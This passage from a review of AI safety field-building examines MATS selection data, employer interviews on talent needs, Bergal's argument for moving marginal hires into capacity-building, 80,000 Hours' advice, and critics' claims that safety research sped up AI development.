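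Thomas-Walters proposes to measure part of this by comparing narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected applicants, as Leaf did. Fellowships already hold the scores of everyone who applied, and they could look up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most of the fellowships are too small to get a clear result on their own, so she suggests that several pool their data.

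A commenter from ML4Good objected that the three best participants in a cohort of 15 often have more impact than all the others combined, and a comparison of borderline applicants leaves them out. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Even so, a programme could add more by helping them than by helping borderline applicants. Suppose the best fellow's career is worth ten times a borderline fellow's, and the programme raises that fellow's chance of entering the field from 90% to 95%. The expected gain is worth 0.5 borderline careers, whereas raising a borderline fellow's chance from 20% to 50% gains only 0.3. A funder could still use the comparison to decide whether to pay for a few more places, but not to judge whether the programme as a whole is worthwhile.

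Other commenters wanted MATS to admit fellows partly at random. Kidd objected that a worse cohort would waste the time of top mentors, who volunteer and want to choose their own fellows, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These objections carry some weight against a lottery, but they don't apply to studying the nine cohorts MATS has already run. MATS could also use its scores for summer 2026 to follow the roughly 63 people on the waiting list as well as those it admitted.

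### What employers told MATS

MATS also asks employers what they need. In 2024 it held 31 interviews with researchers, funders and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, explains that relying on a few people's intuitions about such a large field could have led to serious mistakes. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders.

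Teichman found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise the talented juniors entering the field. They therefore hired people who needed little supervision, and they gave more weight to the opinion of a colleague who had worked with a candidate than to interviews, credentials or even publications. This makes a mentor's reference very valuable and means that what mentors learn about a fellow reaches employers.

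The shortage of supervisors also limits what fellowships can achieve. Suppose the field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It then has room for 300 juniors, and training another 100 adds little until some juniors can work alone or supervise others.

Mentors are scarce, even though 87 people offered to mentor at MATS. Helping a fellow for 12 weeks is a smaller commitment than managing an employee, and some of those 87 were presumably much better mentors than others. In the discussion of the audit, Kidd wrote that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.

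MATS does not pay its mentors, so its budget leaves out their time, an omission Shah complained of in other programmes. If 100 mentors each spend three hours a week on their fellows for 12 weeks, that adds up to 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. They get some research done in return, so the fellowship is a bad use of their time only if they would have achieved more alone or by training their own staff.

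The employers suggested that mentors evaluate every fellow in a standard form, covering qualities such as independence and judgement about which research is worth doing. Some wanted to observe candidates for longer, because three months was often too short to tell whether someone could work without close supervision. Others preferred four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but leave less time for research. The employers also wanted technical fellows to practise on large shared codebases, policy fellows to work inside real institutions, and researchers to learn more about the field outside their own projects.

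Teichman addressed these suggestions to field-builders in general and did not say which of them MATS would adopt. In January 2026 Kidd said that MATS was considering a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. This would help with the shortage, but he did not describe it as a response to the interviews. Alumni feedback more clearly changed the programme, though in a smaller way. It led MATS to cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the summer 2023 programme.

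Employers' predictions also need checking. Most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected to value people who create new lines of research more highly within two years, because AI would do more of the routine experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 interviews had predicted later hiring, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally assessed this, though he thought they had been roughly right.

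### How selective fellowships are

MATS is somewhat easier to get into than the many research fellowships that accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Kidd said MATS had recently accepted 4–5% of people who filled in its first form and about 7% of those who then applied to particular mentors. He put the acceptance rate for the AI company Anthropic's fellowship at about 2%.

These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply repeatedly. If the same 1,000 people apply to ten fellowships with 30 places each, and nobody takes two places, each fellowship accepts 3% of them but 30% get a place overall. According to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, 569 of the applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before.

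Fellowships may still reject many people who would have done well. Applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the MATS cohort. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who compared early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. Of the two who turned out strongest, one was initially rated "below average" and the other "somewhat above average".

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places cannot fully explain the low acceptance rates. Either the organisers think the remaining applicants are not good enough, or no available mentor wants to take them. The review suggests that a fellowship could offer interviews directly to people whom another programme narrowly rejected, which would take very few resources.

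### Kidd's replies about growing too fast

In 2023, critics accused programmes like MATS of training more people than the field could employ, helping AI companies build more powerful systems, and filling the field with people who defer to others. Kidd took all three complaints seriously and answered them in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023).

He replied that alumni were creating jobs. Three had already started research teams or organisations, including Apollo Research. MATS's later figure for founders supports his claim. If 10 of every 100 alumni co-found organisations in pairs, and each organisation employs ten other people, they create 50 jobs. But these organisations also need experienced researchers to supervise their staff, and such researchers are scarce.

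Kidd also counted alumni who went back to universities or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment or gained skills they could use in it later. This is a fair way to judge an individual's outcome but too generous as a test of the programme, because nearly everyone who leaves a research fellowship has gained some skill.

By January 2026 he himself was pointing to a growing gap, estimating that the field grew by about 25% a year while applications to MATS grew by 40–70%. Over three years, the field would roughly double at 25% growth, and applications would more than triple at 50%.

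On AI capabilities, Kidd replied that most fellows already had a background in machine learning or a similar subject and would have worked on AI anyway. He also estimated that adding one safety researcher does enough good to outweigh the harm from adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers.

The 2024 survey suggests that few alumni go into capabilities work. MATS first reported 7%, then corrected this to 1.4%, mainly because two of the five people it had counted were from a later programme and two others had answered late. With the two late answers included, three of 74 respondents were in capabilities work, compared with 56 in alignment research. Even if each of the three did as much harm as 20 typical capabilities researchers, together they would cancel the work of at most 12 safety researchers, by Kidd's estimate.

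That estimate is a guess, but the larger uncertainty is who counts as a safety researcher. MATS explained that alumni on safety teams at leading AI companies generally chose the alignment category. Some of their work may make a company's products more useful and easier to sell, and a ratio of job titles cannot measure whether this speeds up the development that worried the critics.

On deference, Kidd replied that fellows had more contact with each other than with their mentors, heard from researchers who disagreed and sometimes changed mentors. A month into the programme, each fellow had to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. These measures are good ways to encourage independent thought, but Teichman's interviews also show pressure to defer, because a fellow who needs her mentor's reference to get a job has a reason not to argue that his research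 is pointless.

### Which research fellows end up doing

Mentors can tell whether a fellow is good at research more easily than whether the research makes AI safer. Kidd accepts this, and wrote in the discussion of the audit that nobody can directly observe in the near term whether the risk of catastrophe has fallen, and that short-term measures could be very misleading. He gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's judgements of a model's answers shape its behaviour. People in AI safety still seriously disagree about whether this method has helped or harmed their cause. If a fellowship had trained excellent researchers in it and placed them all at AI companies, its records would look the same whether the method had helped or harmed.

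Mentors and employers may also steer fellows towards research that is already popular. Kidd calls mentors MATS's main client, ahead of the fellows. Employers told Teichman they mostly want people who can quickly run experiments in established lines of research, though he thought training people to start new lines might do more good.

MATS tries to resist this pressure. It consults experts with different views and picks some mentors each round for variety. Kidd compares the programme to an index fund, which holds many investments because nobody knows which will do best. He also thinks AI safety has concentrated too heavily on whichever approach seemed best at the time.

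The formula for scoring applicants works against variety, however. It multiplies an applicant's score for research skills by 1 if her experience directly matches the research she is applying to do, but by only 0.6 if it is distant. A biologist who earns 9 out of 10 for research skills therefore gets 5.4, less than a machine learning student who earns 6. This is reasonable for a mentor who needs help with experiments that start soon. But Kidd said in the podcast interview that the people who should pursue new research directions are typically experts in some other field. A low score may keep a biologist from reaching a mentor who would have wanted her.

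## What funders and researchers say about the present balance

Grantmakers, programme directors and senior researchers know things that aren't published, such as which grants failed quietly and which of last year's fellows became useful colleagues. Their opinions are therefore evidence about the balance between field-building and direct work, which nobody has measured well. The weight each opinion deserves depends on what the person has seen and what they would gain or lose if others agreed.

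### Bergal's recommendation

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), Bergal argues that many of the marginal hires at research and policy organisations, meaning the last few people each one takes on, would do more good founding a field-building organisation or helping to set the strategy of one. These employers include Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

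Bergal starts from the multiplier, noting that its size depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easily the recruiter can persuade equally talented people. The surveys and testimonials are evidence only about persuasion. Bergal admits that she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct work, and that people could make various plausible cases.

She is one of the few people who have made grants for technical research and field-building at the same time. When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time evenly between the two. She later chose field-building, partly because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. But she adds that opportunities in technical research now look significantly better than they did in 2021, and she does not estimate today's gap.

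How much research is lost when someone follows Bergal's advice depends on who would replace them. Suppose a new researcher would produce ten units of good a year and the next applicant would produce nine. If the researcher takes a field-building job that would otherwise stay empty, she needs to add only one unit there to make up for leaving. If the next applicant would produce five, she needs to add five. Reports of dozens of qualified applicants for each research role suggest that the loss is small, but employers' difficulty in finding people who can work independently suggests that it is large. Bergal limits her claim to marginal hires, the people research organisations could most easily spare.

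She also has a stake in the answer, because her team needs capable people to start and run the projects it funds. She used the post to advertise for a chief executive at Constellation and early staff at Kairos.

### Who agrees with her

Bergal asked for the opinions of a few people who knew field-building well but did not work on it. She does not say whether any of them disagreed with her, and the supporters she quotes do not all recommend the same thing.

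Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, comes closest to her position. If he could reorganise the field, he would move a decent number of people from research and policy into field-building. A Coefficient grant and a fellowship helped start his career, though he thinks he would probably have entered AI governance eventually. His colleague Trevor Levin also endorsed the post, writing that many projects need a founder or would achieve much more with a couple of great hires.

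Ryan Greenblatt agrees that people do too little field-building, but emphasises that those doing object-level work should spend more of their time on field-building. He thinks the two kinds of work complement each other. Ten researchers who each give half a day a week provide as much time as one full-time recruiter, and none of them has to leave research. Sharing the work this way would work well for mentoring and talks but badly for founding an organisation, which is what Bergal most wants people to do.

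Buck Shlegeris was more cautious. He did not know how many marginal hires could do what Bergal described, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He compared his own organisation, Redwood, with MATS as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which had worked better, though MATS looked at least competitive. He said a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days seemed to have been "wrecked by posterity".

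MATS is only one case. But even if nine out of ten new programmes fail, a rule against joining them could be bad advice if the tenth achieves more than all ten founders would have achieved in research.

Most of these supporters fund field-building, benefited from it or both, so the selection effect that weakens the surveys applies to them too.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also have something to lose. Redwood has hired through MATS, but Bergal lists it among the places whose marginal hires might do more good elsewhere. Shlegeris still encourages his staff to take part in field-building and plans to do a good deal of it himself. This makes his support more convincing than a funder's, although he is encouraging staff to spend only some of their time on field-building, not to leave Redwood for it.

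### 80,000 Hours' advice

80,000 Hours now recommends field-building as one of the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, even for people who would be good at research or policy. It reports that leaders throughout the field broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should switch to field-building. However, 80,000 Hours does field-building itself and receives money from Bergal's team. It also endorses her claim about marginal hires and thanks her for comments on drafts, so its article is not an independent second opinion.

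The article supports its advice with a calculation about BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full-time in AI safety. If its courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption. At 1%, the total would be about ten careers, not many more than the seven its staff could have had in direct work. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the calculation leaves out the work of course facilitators and the alumni who will later leave the field. It also leaves out the people employers would otherwise have hired.

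80,000 Hours acknowledges that field-building jobs have disadvantages for the people who take them. Median pay is lower than in technical work, the experience counts for less outside AI safety, and moving from direct work to field-building is easier than moving back. This last point is a reason for someone undecided to start with direct work, and it gives some support to Kaufman's doubt that people who had spent years on growth could later switch to direct work.

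Field-building can also put people off. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but concedes that those who never get involved are hard to survey. Advisers mostly talk to people who are still interested, so their experience is weak evidence of how often others are put off.

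### Whether newcomers can still catch up

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 argued that recruitment may already be too late for many people. The commenter guessed that about half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems. They would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruitment.

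In the simple growth model, a recruiter who adds one person every two years should switch to direct work two years before the deadline. If half of her recruits never contribute anything, she should switch four years before it. Someone who expects the deadline in three years should then stop recruiting, provided that AI systems will not overtake her own research in the meantime.

One reply was that most of the good that people do in AI safety does not come from their research. Another was that able newcomers will use AI systems to learn faster and not need five years of experience. The first commenter answered that people who cannot contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, and that AI systems could soon replace people who manage AI agents but know little about safety. But the commenter conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

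Given that concession, the objection counts mainly against training thousands of beginners in research. Much of what Bergal wants more of falls outside research training, including introductory workshops for policymakers and journalists, events for people who disagree about AI, and programmes for mid-career professionals.

Another commenter gave a reason to recruit more people now. If donors from Anthropic soon give much more to AI safety, the field will have plenty of money but too few people and projects to spend it on. Training takes time, so the field would need to start recruiting before the money arrives. 80,000 Hours considers such a surge in donations plausible, though far from guaranteed, if the company sells shares to the public.

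Recruits may also have already been doing valuable work. One participant had met dozens of people with experience in other worthy causes who seemed under pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Someone replied that two doctors with backgrounds in public health were now doing exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that such a move can succeed, but not how often it does or what public health lost.

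### Whether field-building has sped up AI development

Some critics think field-building has made the danger from AI worse. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* feared that programmes lead some people into capabilities research. Someone replied with a hypothetical in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS added 500 people to each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1.

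The ratio doesn't show that more capabilities researchers would also make powerful AI arrive sooner. Suppose powerful AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and that progress is proportional to the number of researchers. The extra 500 would bring it forward by about six months, but the larger group of safety researchers would still have done 43% more work by then. Field-building would therefore help if the world mainly lacks safety research, but governments would have about six months less to prepare.

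A commenter from MATS said its alumni hold eight safety jobs for each capabilities job, and guessed that one new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers. That guess is at least ten times Kidd's 2023 estimate, though the commenter thought a figure of ten was also reasonable. By either figure, MATS does far more good than harm if its alumni's safety jobs make AI safer.

Another commenter pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came, loosely speaking, out of efforts to get people working on existential risk. If those companies count, the commenter argued, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far. Bergal replied that field-building should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risks. She thinks the world would face the same dangers without that movement, but be less prepared for them. She added that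 AI now attracts so much outside money and interest that today's programmes can do much less to speed it up. This second argument is more useful to funders because they can affect only future outcomes.

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, gives a detailed history of the problem in *What just happened?* (2026). He is writing about researchers, not recruitment programmes. In his account, people who described their work as alignment helped all three companies build more powerful AI:

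- At OpenAI, they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models and worked on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.
- At DeepMind, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving persuaded the company to make a serious effort on language models after he arrived from OpenAI.
- At Anthropic, the first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

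Some argued that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and prevent a more sudden jump later. Ngo thinks people mostly found such arguments convincing because they wanted to do the work.

Paul Christiano, who worked on the feedback method at OpenAI, disputes part of this history. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model more than 100 times larger that had learned from examples. The preference is evidence that the method made models more appealing, but it does not show how long other companies would have taken to adopt it.

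Ngo saw some of these events himself and is harsh about his own part in them, which makes his account more credible. But he relies on memory and on guesses about other people's motives, and he wants researchers to leave the field for an alternative he is developing. He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he concludes that the field contains too much harmful and deceptive work to justify promoting it broadly. In a companion post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he lists building automated alignment researchers and trusting Anthropic too much among the strategies that seem likely to repeat earlier mistakes.

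If Ngo is right, AI safety could be in the meta trap even if 95% of its money went to direct work, because that work would be doing harm and each new recruit would add to the harm.

Higher standards would not solve this problem. *AI safety undervalues founders* dismisses the worry that rapid growth will lower the field's quality, because funders and advanced programmes can reject weak candidates and forums can moderate more strictly. But the researchers in Ngo's history were very able and would have passed any such test. One commenter on that post complained that growth was sending talent to the AI companies and had pressured many people to understate the risks.

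### Which kinds of field-building are good

Other critics object more to how the field recruits than to how much. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Chris Clay wanted more routes for people who are not researchers. Celia Ford, writing in the online publication Transformer, criticised the field's insularity, and a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed that the field overemphasises quick progress within existing approaches. Another reader complained about funders who want a certain number of people to start working full-time on AI safety. Someone else thought Ford's criticism was out of date because field-builders now look for people outside their own community, and cited BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements.

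None of these critics, including Ngo, argues for simply moving money from field-building to the research the field does now. That is a problem for the simplest version of the meta trap argument, that a movement should recruit less and do more of its existing direct work.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, agreed with Bergal that anyone who counts the AI companies as a harm caused by field-building must count its benefits just as broadly. He still found it plausible, though not obvious, that the overall effect so far had been strongly negative. He thinks the kind of field-building matters most, because some is predictably extremely good and some is predictably extremely bad, and the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved.

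When asked how to tell programmes apart, Habryka gave a rough test. He is suspicious of programmes that mostly put people where they have incentives to build more powerful AI or gain power themselves. He favours those that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. LessWrong is meant to be the second kind, so his test favours his own work.

Two of the nine people in Bergal's testimonials work at AI companies, Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu at OpenAI. Bergal presents their careers as successes. A programme that mainly produced careers like theirs would do badly on Habryka's test, even though a safety researcher inside a company might stop the company from releasing something dangerous.

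Habryka said he was happy to register predictions about whole classes of field-building. If Bergal did the same for the programmes her team funds, they could compare their predictions with what the participants are doing in two years. They would first have to agree whether a safety job at an AI company counts as a success.
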